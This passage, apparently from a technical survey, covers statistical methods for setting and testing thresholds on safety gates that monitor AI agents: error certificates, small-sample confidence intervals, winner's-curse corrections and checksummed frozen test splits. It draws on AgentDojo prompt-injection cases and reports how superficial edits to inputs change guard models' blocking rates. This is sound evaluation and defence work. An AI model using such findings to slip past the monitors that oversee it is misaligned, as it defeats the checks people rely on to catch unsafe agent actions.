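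Zhang and colleagues used 20 thresholds and δ = 0.1. They drew 40,000 simulated agent runs and took one action from each, because actions in the same run are not independent. With no limit on harm, about 69% of the actions would run directly, and their true average harm was 0.0048. The safety margin was about 0.010, twice that harm, so the method couldn't certify the unrestricted gate at any limit below about 0.015. At a limit of 0.014, it cut the share of actions running directly to 62%, although the unrestricted gate's true harm was already well below that limit. Below 0.014, it certified nothing.

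With 160,000 runs, it could certify a limit of 0.009 in every repetition and 0.008 in 8 of 20. The true harm never exceeded the limit in these tests, so the bound was valid but much more conservative than necessary.

Hoeffding's margin is large because it does not depend on how rare harm is. If the same actions had produced a yes-or-no outcome with a rate of 0.48%, an exact binomial test at the same confidence would have given an upper limit of about 0.6%, compared with nearly 1.5% from Hoeffding. The difference matters even more for small splits. Certifying a 5% limit for one preset threshold with no failures and δ = 0.1 takes 461 cases with Hoeffding but 45 with the binomial test. A team testing an agent on a few dozen episodes should therefore use yes-or-no labels and an exact test if it can. For graded harm, bounds that account for variance are often tighter when harm is rare.

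### What each guarantee covers

These methods limit different quantities, and their guarantees take different forms:

| Method | What it limits | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile of held-out scores (Davidov and colleagues) | How often the gate acts | None stated; the average error was below 1.2 points |
| Conformal calibration (Bista and colleagues) | Share of safe cases stopped | Holds on average over calibration sets |
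| Ranked safe scores (Gao) | Share of safe cases stopped | At most a 5% chance that the threshold breaks the limit |
| Learn-then-Test (Messoudi and Mansar) | Share of allowed cases that are unsafe | At most a 10% chance of certifying a threshold that breaks the limit |
| Hoeffding's inequality (Zhang and colleagues) | Average harm of actions run directly | At most a 10% chance of certifying a threshold that breaks the limit |

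The first three don't limit missed unsafe cases. Learn-then-Test limits them indirectly, but its limit depends on how common unsafe cases are. About half the runs in ATBench are unsafe, so a limit of 5% unsafe runs is hard to meet there. If only 1% of an agent's real runs are unsafe, a gate that blocks nothing meets the same limit. A limit on false alarms doesn't depend on how common unsafe cases are, because it concerns only safe cases.

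A certificate is also easy to misread, because the 10% chance of error applies to the whole procedure, including the times when it certifies nothing. Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, point out that the chance of error among issued certificates can be higher. Suppose 1,000 teams test gates that can't meet the limit at any threshold. Up to about 100 of them will get a certificate by luck, and all of those certificates will be wrong.

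Haroon and Fleming used Learn-then-Test to select safe training recordings for simulated robots, with 200 labelled recordings per task. Their limit was that at most 25% of the selected recordings could be unsafe, and they certified this on four of 15 tasks. The guarantee covers only the fixed pool from which they drew the labelled sample, so they could use an exact test for sampling from a finite pool and didn't need to assume anything about future data. An agent team could certify a stored set of episodes in the same way, but the certificate wouldn't cover later episodes.

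Repeated attempts weaken a certificate too. If a team fails to get a certificate, changes the gate and retests it on the same calibration split, each attempt gives it another chance to pass by luck. After five unsuitable gates, the chance of at least one false certificate could be about 41%, even if the tests were independent. The changes may also fit the gate to those particular cases, and then the guarantee no longer holds.

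### When maximising utility is better

If a team knows how bad each kind of error is, an arbitrary limit on the error rate can lead to a worse decision. Suppose missing an unsafe action is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. If the gate's scores are accurate probabilities, the team should block any action with more than a 1 in 21 chance (about 4.8%) of being unsafe. This threshold depends only on the 20 to 1 ratio, so the team doesn't need to search for it on benchmark data and risk overfitting.

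Davidov and colleagues make a similar case for their maths gate. If stopping and handing the problem to a person has a known value, the model should continue only while its chance of success is worth more than that. They prove that this rule does at least as well as never stopping, provided the estimates of that chance are perfect. A fixed stopping rate can't adapt to the difficulty of the problems. One of their models solved 87% of school-level problems but only 16% of competition problems, so a rule that stopped 10% of solutions on each would let most of the wrong competition answers through.

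In the worked example, the gate's best utility with unlimited data is 0.71, counting both kinds of error equally. A 5% limit on false alarms reduces this to 0.63. That loss of 0.08 is larger than the average regret of about 0.03 from picking the threshold with the highest measured utility on 60 episodes. Certifying a 10% limit with 40 safe episodes lowers utility further, typically to 0.48. If the two errors matter equally, the team should maximise utility even with this small split, and measure the result on new episodes.

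However, teams rarely know their costs this well, and the conclusion can depend on them. Okutomi compared a prompt that let the model abstain after criticising its own answer with one that forced it to answer. Abstaining reduced the average loss by 0.028 when the penalty for each abstention was 0.25, but increased it by 0.036 when the penalty was 0.40. Testing more questions would have made the estimates of these differences more precise, but would not have shown which penalty was right.

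Scores are also often poor estimates of probability. Messoudi and Mansar tested a rule that treated them as accurate probabilities. To meet a 5% limit, for example, the rule allowed every case with a score below 0.05. It exceeded the limit in 42% of the settings where they could measure this, and once by 73 percentage points.

A limit on false alarms can also reflect a practical constraint. Bista and colleagues give the example of a security team that receives 50,000 emails a day, nearly all legitimate. At a 1% false-alarm rate, analysts must review about 500 legitimate emails a day, and at 1.5% about 750. If they have time for only 500, the team can set the limit at 1% before seeing any scores. A team that tries limits of 5%, 10% and 15% and keeps the one with the best results is again choosing its threshold by how well it scores.

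## Error bars on evaluations with few items

A team measures its finished gate on a limited number of episodes, so the resulting rates need error bars no matter how it set the threshold. Two papers on testing language models recommend different ways to calculate them, and the difference matters most for small samples, such as 20 unsafe episodes.

### The usual formula

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in an evaluation as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent scores varies around the true average in a roughly normal pattern. For n yes-or-no results with a measured rate p, this leads to a simple 95% interval:

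p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

Miller mainly criticizes researchers for printing the highest score in bold without checking whether noise could explain the lead. When two models answer the same questions, he recommends calculating the difference on each question and putting the error bar on the average difference. In one of his examples, the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, and pairing them reduces the variance by a third. Pairing also reduced the variance when comparing the two thresholds in the worked example.

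Under the assumptions of that example, Miller calculates that even a paired test needs about 970 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 percentage points. With 60 questions, the true difference would have to be about 12 points for the same chance of detection.

Miller notes that the formula needs a large number of questions, but doesn't say how many are enough. In one example, he applies it to a set of 164.

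### When the intervals are too narrow

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT) are too narrow when an evaluation has fewer than a few hundred items. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they simulated 200 evaluations at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000. They then measured coverage, the share of intervals that contained the true rate.

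With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow on small samples. Wilson intervals and Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior on the true rate both kept coverage close to 95%. After S successes in N trials, the Bayesian interval is the middle 95% of the true rate's posterior distribution, Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S).

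A shortfall of 2.5 points sounds minor, but it is an average over all true rates, and the usual formula does worst near 0% and 100%. A good gate's detection rate is likely to be in that region. The binomial distribution gives these coverages for 95% intervals from 20 unsafe episodes:

| Method | True detection rate 80% | True detection rate 95% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Usual formula | 92% | 64% |
| Wilson | 96% | 92% |
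| Bayesian | 96% | 92% |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 98% | 98% |

The exact method computes the interval directly from binomial probabilities, and its coverage is never below 95%. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson and Bayesian intervals because exact intervals are usually wider than necessary. For a safety claim, guaranteed coverage may justify the wider interval.

Their main simulation also favours the Bayesian method, because it drew the true rates from the distribution that the method assumes. They repeated it with other distributions and with fixed true rates. The mismatch made some Bayesian intervals too wide on small samples, but their coverage generally didn't fall below that of the usual formula.

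The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Both recommend error bars on every evaluation, paired comparisons, and an allowance for related questions. Bowyer and colleagues accept the usual formula for thousands of items but decline to name an exact size at which it becomes reliable. They argue that there is little reason to risk using it, because the alternatives are as easy to use and no worse on large samples. For a team with 20 unsafe episodes, their advice is the safer choice.

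### No misses among 20 unsafe episodes

If a gate catches all 20 unsafe episodes in its test split, its measured miss rate is 0, and the usual formula gives an interval of 0 ± 1.96 √(0 × 1/20). This interval has zero width, even though 20 episodes can't prove that the gate is perfect. Bowyer and colleagues found intervals like this in real results from a 20-question test of tool use.

A better approach is to ask which miss rates could plausibly produce this result. If the true miss rate is m and the episodes are independent, the gate catches all 20 with probability (1 − m)^20. That is 36% for a miss rate of 5%, 12% for 10%, and about 1% for 20%. The exact one-sided 95% limit is the miss rate at which the probability falls to 5%:

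(1 − m)^20 = 0.05

1 − m = 0.05^(1/20) = 0.861

m = 0.139

The team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the gate misses at most 13.9% of unsafe episodes. A two-sided 95% interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so its upper end is 16.8%. The one-sided Bayesian limit is 13.3%.

One miss in 20 unsafe episodes raises the upper confidence limit on the miss rate from 13.9% to 21.6%. Even with no misses, lowering the limit to 5% takes 59 unsafe episodes, which is also the number of safe cases Gao's rule requires to certify a 5% false-alarm limit.

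### Ten variants of one task

These calculations assume independent episodes. Suppose instead that a team gets 200 unsafe episodes by writing 20 tasks and making ten variants of each with different names and amounts. As with AgentDojo's shared attack goals, the gate's results on these 200 episodes probably carry less information than results on 200 independent ones.

Miller recommends a clustered standard error for such data:

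SE² (clustered) = SE² (usual) + (1/n²) × Σ (xᵢ − p)(xⱼ − p)

Each x is 1 for a catch and 0 for a miss, and p is the overall detection rate. The sum covers every pair of different variants of the same task, counting each pair in both orders. If two variants tend to have the same result, their product is positive on average and the standard error grows. For the 200 episodes, the result depends on the correlation between variants:

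| Correlation | Standard error | Equivalent independent episodes |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 2.8 points | 200 |
| 0.2 | 4.7 points | 71 |
| 1 | 8.9 points | 20 |

A close parallel in Miller's real data is MGSM, a maths test with 250 questions, each in ten languages. Its clustered standard error was 1.88 times the one that treats all 2,500 items as independent. This implies a correlation of about 0.28 between scores on versions of the same question, so the 2,500 items give about as much precision as 700 independent ones. The ratio was 3.05 for DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, but only 1.10 for RACE-H, another reading test.

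Repeated attempts at the same task also add less information than new tasks. In an example where question difficulty is spread evenly, Miller shows that answering each question six times reduces the variance by five-ninths. Unlimited attempts would reduce it by only two-thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions.

The clustered formula still relies on the central limit theorem, and Bowyer and colleagues found that its intervals were too narrow on small samples. The only method they tried that had the right coverage was a Bayesian model in which each task has its own success rate, which varies around an overall rate. However, they again simulated the data from that model.

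If the gate catches all 200 variants, the clustered standard error is zero, like the ordinary one, and we can't estimate from the data how strongly the variants are correlated. The upper limit on the miss rate is 1.5% if we treat the variants as independent and 13.9% if we count only the 20 tasks. The second limit is valid however strong the correlation is.

### Intervals for F1 and for the difference between two rates

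The usual formula applies to averages, whereas a gate's F1 is a ratio of total counts. (Some reading tests give every answer its own F1 and average the results. The usual method for averages works there if there are enough questions.)

Bowyer and colleagues give an approximate standard error for a gate's F1:

SE(F1) ≈ √(F1(1 − F1)(2 − F1) / (2TP + FP + FN))

Neither F1 nor this formula includes correctly allowed safe episodes, so adding many easy ones does not make F1 more precise. The earlier example had 100 episodes, with 8 catches, 2 misses and 9 false alarms. Its F1 is 0.59 with a standard error of about 0.11, which gives an interval of 0.37 to 0.81.

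This approximation can also fail on small samples, so Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval. They add one to each of the four counts (catches, misses, false alarms and correctly allowed episodes), then use a Dirichlet distribution to draw 2,000 plausible sets of true shares. They calculate F1 for each set and report the middle 95% of the values. For the same example, this gives an interval of about 0.36 to 0.76. In their simulations, the Bayesian intervals had close to the intended coverage, while bootstrap intervals were too narrow.

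Detection rate minus false-alarm rate is easier to handle because it is the difference between two averages from separate samples. If a gate catches 16 of 20 unsafe episodes and stops 4 of 40 safe ones, its utility is 0.70, and the usual formula gives an interval of 0.50 to 0.90. Newcombe's hybrid score method, which combines the Wilson intervals for the two rates, gives 0.45 to 0.83. Bowyer and colleagues mention this method as better than the usual formula but harder to implement.

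### Intervals at a selected threshold

Even with the right formula, a confidence interval is wrong if the threshold was chosen on the same episodes, because selection tends to inflate the measured score. The true score then tends to fall below a 95% interval more often than the about 2.5% of the time expected for a threshold fixed in advance.

If a team keeps the best of K equally good candidates with independent errors, the chance that the true score is below the winner's 95% interval is 1 − 0.975^K, or about 10% for four candidates and 33% for 16. As with optimism in the winner's score, this chance is smaller when the candidates are thresholds on one gate than when they are judges that make unrelated mistakes.

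If a team lowers one gate's threshold until it catches all 20 unsafe episodes, the 13.9% upper limit on its miss rate still holds, even though the team chose the threshold using those episodes. The limit is wrong only if none of the 20 comes from the lowest-scoring 13.9% of all unsafe episodes, and the chance of that is 5% wherever the threshold ends up. The limit no longer holds if the team tries many judges and keeps one that catches all 20. If 16 judges each truly miss 13.9% of unsafe episodes and their mistakes are independent, there is a 56% chance that at least one will catch all 20.

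### What a fresh test split costs

The simplest remedy is a separate test split. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) compared this with other corrections in simulated A/B tests, in which a company tries two versions of something on random groups of people and keeps the better one. Each simulated test had 20 to 100 people in total, and they repeated each setting 20,000 times.

Splitting the sample nearly eliminated the bias in the winner's score. When the two versions were equally good, the intervals also had close to the intended coverage. But the choice and the measurement each use less data, so the worse version wins more often and the intervals are wider.

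We can apply Berman and colleagues' formula for the extra regret to the worked example. Suppose one of two thresholds is truly better by 0.10. Choosing between them on all 60 episodes gives an average regret of 0.011. Choosing on 30 raises the average regret to 0.019, and the standard error of the utility measured on the other 30 is about 0.14, compared with 0.10 for all 60.

Cross-fitting makes fuller use of the data. The team chooses a threshold on each half, measures it on the other half and averages the two results. This was often the best method for reducing bias when the versions were similar, but its intervals could be too narrow on small samples. The two halves may also give different thresholds, in which case the average doesn't describe the threshold the team deploys.

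No correction was best for every purpose. When one version was much better than the others, the uncorrected score worked well, because chance rarely changed the winner. With yes-or-no outcomes and small samples, even sample splitting gave intervals that were too narrow. These were t-intervals, which have much the same weakness as the usual formula, so an exact or Wilson interval on the fresh episodes would probably do better.

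### Correcting the interval without new episodes

If a team can't spare any episodes for a separate test, it can widen the interval to allow for the search. Simultaneous intervals are wide enough that all of them contain their true values with 95% probability. The winner's interval is one of them, so it is valid however the team picked the winner. The simplest version, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% error equally among the candidates, as *CASEL* did with its 20 thresholds.

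For 16 candidates, each interval must have an error rate of at most 0.05/16, or about 0.3%. The limit after no misses among 20 episodes becomes 1 − (0.05/16)^(1/20), or 25.1%. This is almost the same as the limit from keeping half of the episodes for testing:

| How the team uses its 20 unsafe episodes | 95% limit after no misses |
|---|---:|
| Tests one gate fixed in advance on all 20 | 13.9% |
| Tries 16 judges on all 20, with a Bonferroni correction | 25.1% |
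| Chooses on 10 and tests on the other 10 | 25.9% |

The correction lets the team use every episode for choosing, but the team must list all the candidates in advance. It can't do this if a prompt optimiser writes new candidates in response to earlier scores. A fresh split works regardless of how the team or its software searched for candidates.

Bonferroni is often too cautious because it counts candidates with little chance of being the best as well as close competitors. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) proposes the zoom correction, which gives most of the permitted error to candidates that could plausibly be the best. The resulting interval approaches an ordinary one when one candidate is far ahead and is the same as Bonferroni's when all are close. The method works whatever the correlation between candidates, and the interval can extend further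 below the measured score than above it.

In the version that assumes nothing about these correlations, the distance r from the winner's measured score to the lower end of the interval solves:

0.05 = Σ S(max{r, (gapⱼ − r)/3})

Here gapⱼ is how far candidate j trails the winner, and S(x) is the probability that a single measurement is off by more than x. A candidate that trails far behind adds almost nothing to the sum, so r can be smaller.

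The correction rarely helps on a small split. Zrnic and Fithian show that the lower end of the interval improves on Bonferroni only if some candidate trails the selected one by more than four times the Bonferroni margin. If 16 thresholds each have a standard error of 0.10, the margin is about 0.30, so a threshold would have to trail by 1.2. A useful gate's thresholds almost never differ that much in utility, because the worst score about zero and the best score at most 1. With 600 episodes, the margin is about 0.095 and the required gap about 0.38, so the correction can start to discount poor thresholds. If the team knows how the errors are correlated, a more exact version can give narrower intervals, especially for thresholds that share most of their episodes.

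The same method can show which thresholds might truly be the best. With 60 episodes and 16 candidates, it can't rule out any threshold whose measured utility is within about 0.60 of the highest.

### What a report on a gate should state

Miller suggests printing the number of questions and clusters beside each score. A report on a gate should give these counts separately for safe and unsafe episodes, because the detection rate and the false-alarm rate come from different samples. If several episodes share a task or an attacker's goal, the report should also give the number of distinct tasks and goals.

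A team should report each rate with an interval and name the method used to compute it. After a perfect record on 20 episodes, a "95% interval" can be anywhere from zero to 16.8 percentage points wide, depending on the method. The team should also report how many thresholds, judge models and wordings it tried, and whether it measured the final rates on the same episodes it used to choose among them.

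For the gate in the opening example, the report could read: "We tried 99 thresholds on 20 unsafe and 20 safe episodes and chose 0.62. We then tested it once on 200 new episodes, each from a different task. It caught 77 of 100 unsafe episodes (95% Wilson interval 68% to 84%) and stopped 15 of 100 safe ones (9% to 23%)." Readers who prefer an exact interval can calculate one from these counts.

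## Frozen and checksummed splits

When a team reports that it tested its gate once on new episodes, readers have to trust that it fixed the threshold first and did not choose episodes to suit that threshold. The team can make part of this claim checkable by freezing the test split, which means fixing the list of episodes before tuning and publishing a checksum of the list so that readers can detect any later change to it.

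### Checksums and manifests

A checksum is a short string computed from a file's contents. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns a file of any size into 64 hexadecimal digits. The same contents always give the same checksum, and even a tiny change gives a completely different one. For example, the SHA-256 checksum of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody has found two different files with the same SHA-256 checksum, so a team that has published a file's checksum can't swap in another file unnoticed.

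The file to hash is a manifest, a list of everything that defines the test:

| Entry | What a team could change if the manifest left it out |
|---|---|
| Item identifiers, each with a checksum of the item's content | Drop hard episodes or reword them |
| Order of the items | Run the tasks in a more favourable order |
| Labels | Relabel a missed episode as safe |
| Random seeds | Rerun the agent until it behaves well |
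| Versions of the model and prompt | Test a different gate from the one it tuned |

The order of tasks matters when one task affects the next. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found in *AI Agents That Matter* that WebArena's copy of Reddit limits how often an agent can post, so posting tasks run one after another are more likely to fail. The limit affected 30 of the 129 Reddit tasks in the evaluation of one agent.

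The model version matters because a threshold suits only the scores it was set on. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, kept a probe and its threshold fixed while updating the underlying language model. In the worst of 18 comparisons, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although AUROC never changed by more than 0.006.

### From splitting to testing

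A team that wants a checkable result can work in this order:

1. **Split.** It assigns episodes to the development, calibration and test splits by a stated rule.
2. **Hash.** It writes a manifest for each split and publishes the checksums where it can't change the date.
3. **Tune.** It chooses the judge model and its instructions on the development split, then sets the threshold on the calibration split.
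4. **Record.** It writes down the finished gate, including the threshold, whether a score equal to the threshold raises an alarm, and which rates it will report. It hashes this file too.
5. **Test.** It verifies the checksums, runs the gate once on the test split and reports the result, whatever it is.

*Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026), a study of an agent that answers business questions from databases, used this kind of procedure. The researchers verified every hash just before the test, ran each system once on 80 tasks and ruled out reusing the test split. If 80 tasks were too few to tell two systems apart, they left the comparison unresolved. They had used another 80 tasks repeatedly, including to choose a threshold, and they call every figure from those tasks optimistic.

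The fourth step also covers what happens when no setting is good enough. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) looked for rules that stop a language model's reasoning early without losing much accuracy. The researchers fixed three targets in advance and promised not to relax them. No rule met the most cautious target, and they reported this failure as the finding.

Any change to the gate after the test means repeating the process. *Actions with Receipts* (2026), a paper on auditing agents that use tools, requires a new manifest and a fresh test whenever a threshold, prompt or model version changes.

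### Redrawing the split

Without a frozen split, a team can get a better result by dividing its episodes again. Suppose it has 120 episodes, 40 unsafe and 80 safe, and puts a random half of each kind in the test split. The gate's threshold is already fixed and gives a true utility of 0.70, as in the worked example. The measured utility varies across random divisions with a standard deviation of about 0.07. If the team draws ten divisions and keeps the best, it will report about 0.81 on average, only because easier episodes ended up in the test split.

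A published checksum matches only one split, so the team can't redraw the split afterwards without readers noticing. The team could still draw ten splits in private and publish the checksum of the best one. To rule this out, it should publish the checksum before the gate has scored any of the episodes, or split the episodes by a rule that anyone can repeat.

*Minimal-Intervention KV Retention via Set-Conditioned Diversity* (2026), a study of how to reduce a language model's memory use, used a simple rule of this kind. The researchers hashed the identifier of each of 500 maths problems, treated the hash as a number and divided it by five. Problems with a remainder of 0 or 1 went into the development split (201 problems), and the rest went into the final test (299). The researchers could still have chosen different remainders, but they had much less freedom than with a random seed. A team evaluating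 agents can hash the identifier of each task family instead, which keeps related tasks in the same split.

### What a matching checksum leaves open

A matching checksum shows that the items are the same as before, but not when the team made the list, unless someone outside the team recorded the date. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* discloses that the researchers stored their hashes in their own code repository, not with an outside registry.

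A checksum also can't show that nobody looked at the items. In *The Holdout Is a One-Way Door* (2026), a software developer describes this problem in a project to recognise songs in concert recordings. Suppose the developer sees which songs the model confuses in the test, adds a feature to separate them and runs the test again. The test results have now shaped the model, even though no test label has entered the training data and the checksum hasn't changed. The project also had an integrity check that compared a recorded value with a recalculated one. The two values matched because both came from the same contaminated calculation.

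A checksum also doesn't show that the split is large enough. *GroundedGEO* (2026), a study of search rankings written by language models, has a carefully frozen split, but its holdout contains only 10 queries. Even with zero errors in 10 episodes, the upper limit on the error rate is about 26%, as in the previous section.

A frozen split may also contain a different proportion of unsafe actions than real use. *Beyond Plausible Prediction* (2026) presents SafeWebWorld, a safety benchmark for web agents with a frozen test of 600 safe and 2,400 unsafe examples. The test has plenty of unsafe examples for measuring detection, but a gate's precision or F1 on it would greatly overstate the gate's performance on an agent whose actions are nearly all safe.

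### Gao's one-use test

Gao followed the whole sequence in a study of alarms on AgentDojo. Gao divided the security cases by user task, with 345 for fitting the monitors, 119 for calibration and 119 for the test. The test manifest listed ten runs of each test case, or 1,190 runs, with the ten random seeds fixed in advance. Gao hashed the thresholds and then used the manifest once.

Of the 1,190 runs, 25 did not finish, and Gao kept them in the record without replacing them. Agents may crash more often on some tasks than others, so replacing failed runs could skew the sample. Rerunning until something works also gives a team another way to redraw its sample. Gao also added no cases to make up the shortfall of two unsafe ones.

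Because the plan was frozen, Gao could not raise the threshold slightly to hide the excess false alarms at the 10% limit, or promote the monitor with the best AUROC to the main result, since Gao had already named it as a secondary analysis. Gao also ran the test as planned even though the fitting data had suggested that activations would add nothing, with an AUROC of 0.888 for the combined monitor and 0.902 for text alone.

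Gao corrected one mistake after the test and disclosed the correction. The threshold file from before the test treated a score equal to the threshold as an alarm, but the statistical rule requires a score strictly above it. The correction changed no decisions because no test score equalled a threshold.

Other researchers can check the hashes and recalculate the reported rates from the stored scores. They can't use the published package to check how the scores were produced, because it doesn't rerun the agent or refit the monitors.

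### Test requests that were also in the training set

The refusal dataset in the same study, LASR, shows why a team should compare its splits as well as hash them. Of the 969 requests in the published test set, 207 are also in the training set, and 52 of these were among the requests Gao used for calibration. Both files could still have valid checksums, because a file's checksum doesn't show whether its contents overlap with another file's.

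The overlap had little effect on the results here. On the 762 requests that appear only in the test set, the combined monitor caught 71% of refusals at the 5% limit, compared with 72% on the full set. At the 10% limit, it caught 77%, compared with 78% on the full set. But Gao could not have known this without repeating the analysis. Gao claims no guarantee for the full set because the guarantee requires independent cases.

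A team can easily find exact repeats across splits by hashing each item separately and comparing the hashes. *Actions with Receipts* makes this comparison for document identifiers, document contents, claims and task families. Under its rules, any match makes the test results invalid until the researchers repair the split.

### Paraphrases and shared templates

Item hashes catch only exact copies. "Pay the electricity bill in my inbox" and "Settle the power company's invoice" describe the same job but have unrelated checksums. *Tmax* (2026), a method for training agents to use a command line, flags any training task that shares 13 consecutive tokens with a benchmark task. This would find a copied passage inside a longer text, but it would not match the two requests about the bill.

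A team therefore needs to group related tasks before splitting them, and the right group isn't always obvious. In the concert project, each row of data was a pair of performances, and no pair appeared on both sides of the split. But one performance could be in a training pair with a second and in a test pair with a third. AgentDojo has the same structure, because each security case pairs a user task with an attacker's goal. Splitting by case lets the same user tasks and goals appear on both sides. Splitting by user task, as Gao did, still allows the same goals in every split.

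Keeping both user tasks and goals separate between splits means discarding many cases. Workspace's 240 cases combine 40 user tasks with 6 goals. If a team puts half of the tasks and half of the goals in each split, each split has 20 × 3 = 60 cases. The team must drop the other 120 because they pair a task from one split with a goal from the other.

*Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) measures how much the choice of group can matter. It uses 1,220 steps from AgentDojo runs, each labelled safe or unsafe, and a deliberately crude rule that reads only the tool's name. The rule predicts whichever label was more common for that tool in the training data, or the most common label overall if the tool is new.

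The rule had an F1 of 0.901 on a split that mixed AgentDojo's four environments but kept each interaction whole. Its F1 fell to 0.495 when each environment was held out in turn, because only 17% of steps used a tool that also appeared in the other environments. A gate could do well on the first kind of split by learning which tools usually appear in unsafe steps. That may be acceptable for an agent that will only use those tools, but a high score on that split is little evidence of how the gate would handle new ones.

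### What Shortcut Sensitivity pins and hashes

Demirkiran and Ernstberger went on to test whether superficial edits change a guard's decisions. They recorded or hashed the following:

- They recorded the exact revisions of the public datasets and of TS-Guard, a published guard model, since the owners can update the online files.
- They hashed their compressed copy of TS-Guard, because compression can change a model's decisions. On 64 unedited steps, the copy agreed with the published results on 63.
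- They hashed the instructions and answer format for the commercial models acting as guards.
- After the runs, they hashed the commercial models' raw responses, which they did not publish. The checksum ties the published totals to one particular file.

They also used hashes to pick the 64 steps. They divided the eligible steps into eight groups by environment and label, hashed each step's identifier together with a fixed number, sorted the hashes and took the first eight in each group. This kept them from choosing steps after seeing how the edits affected the guards.

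A manifest should include the exact text of the input, because edits to that text can change how many steps a model blocks. Rewording a marker around outside content made Claude Haiku 4.5 block 8.3 percentage points fewer steps, and replacing tool names with meaningless codes made it block 11.5 points more. Neither edit had much effect on GPT-5.6 Luna.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger caution that "frozen" does not mean preregistered, because they had already seen the labels and earlier guard decisions. They also could not hash Haiku or Luna, because both models run on the providers' computers. They fixed the model name and provider instead, but this protects less than a checksum would if the provider changes the model.

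### Missing holdouts in agent benchmarks

A team can freeze its own split, but many public benchmarks have no separate test set. Kapoor and colleagues surveyed 33 agent benchmarks and found that 17 had no held-out set and no stated plan to add one. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), an earlier version of the survey, covered 17 benchmarks, 7 of which had neither.

They argue that the more general an agent is meant to be, the more its test should differ from the tasks its developers can see:

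| What the benchmark is meant to measure | What to hold out | Benchmarks with a suitable holdout |
|---|---|---:|
| One fixed kind of problem | New examples of the same kind | 1 of 2 |
| One task under changing conditions | Examples from different conditions | 4 of 10 |
| Any task in one domain, such as web browsing | Whole tasks | 3 of 18 |
| Tasks in any domain | Whole domains | 0 of 3 |

Only 8 of the 33 benchmarks had a suitable holdout, even though the last column includes planned ones. Kapoor and colleagues often had to guess what a benchmark was meant to measure.

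Their main example is STeP, an agent that led the WebArena leaderboard with 35.8% of tasks completed. Its developers wrote fixed procedures for WebArena's tasks. To open a user's profile on the Reddit copy, for example, STeP adds a standard ending to the web address, which would stop working if the site changed its addresses. This was reasonable for the developers' goal of handling tasks known in advance, but it makes the score a poor guide to STeP's performance on other sites. A gate with rules written for a benchmark's known attacks would have the same weakness, and no amount of extra data on those attacks would reveal it.

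These counts date from May 2025 at the latest. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says that, in general, language-model benchmarks commonly have a public set for development and a private one for testing, but it is unclear how many of the 17 have since added held-out tasks. Some newer benchmarks were built with them. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026), which tests whether agent logs are enough to find the cause of a failure, froze a holdout of 216 records before running any model. These records come from the same generator as the rest, so they test new examples of familiar failures, not new kinds of failure.

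### What a frozen test costs

The team can't use test episodes for tuning, which matters most when unsafe episodes are as scarce as they are on AgentDojo (see the opening section). The team can also use each test split to answer only one question, and if its collection is small, it can't keep making new splits after disappointing results.

A benchmark that generates its tasks can avoid some of this problem. *FinalityBench* (2026), which tests agents that handle payments, tuned two settings on its public split and measured them again on a newly generated one. The tuned version did $37.48 worse on the new split than on the public one, while an untuned version did $3.85 worse. The tuned version still beat the default settings, so tuning helped, but less than the public split suggested. With only one new split, the comparison gives a rough idea of how much of the drop was due to chance.

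Freezing can also preserve a mistake. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), a study of how language models handle conflicting information, hashed its system, data and scoring program, then ran the first test once. The checksums stayed valid throughout, but the researchers later found that the rule for matching answers was too lenient and set the results aside.

Even a sound test becomes less reliable over time, because its items may end up in the training data of later models or an agent may find the answers online during the test. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) cites accuracy drops of up to 8% when researchers rebuilt a well-known maths test with new questions. A frozen test also can't include attacks that appeared after it was frozen.

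Keeping the test secret slows this decline, and Kapoor and colleagues recommend that developers consider it. But outsiders can't find wrong labels or near-copies in a test they can't see. When developers can't release the data, *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends publishing hashes, the split manifest where possible, and a program that scores submissions. Developers can also release the items once they retire the test, so that anyone can check the files against the original checksum.

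A checksum keeps a file secret only if nobody can guess the file's contents. A list of 40 safe-or-unsafe labels has about a trillion possible versions, few enough for a fast computer to hash them all and find the match. Developers can prevent this by adding a long random string to the file before hashing it, and they can reveal the string when they release the labels.
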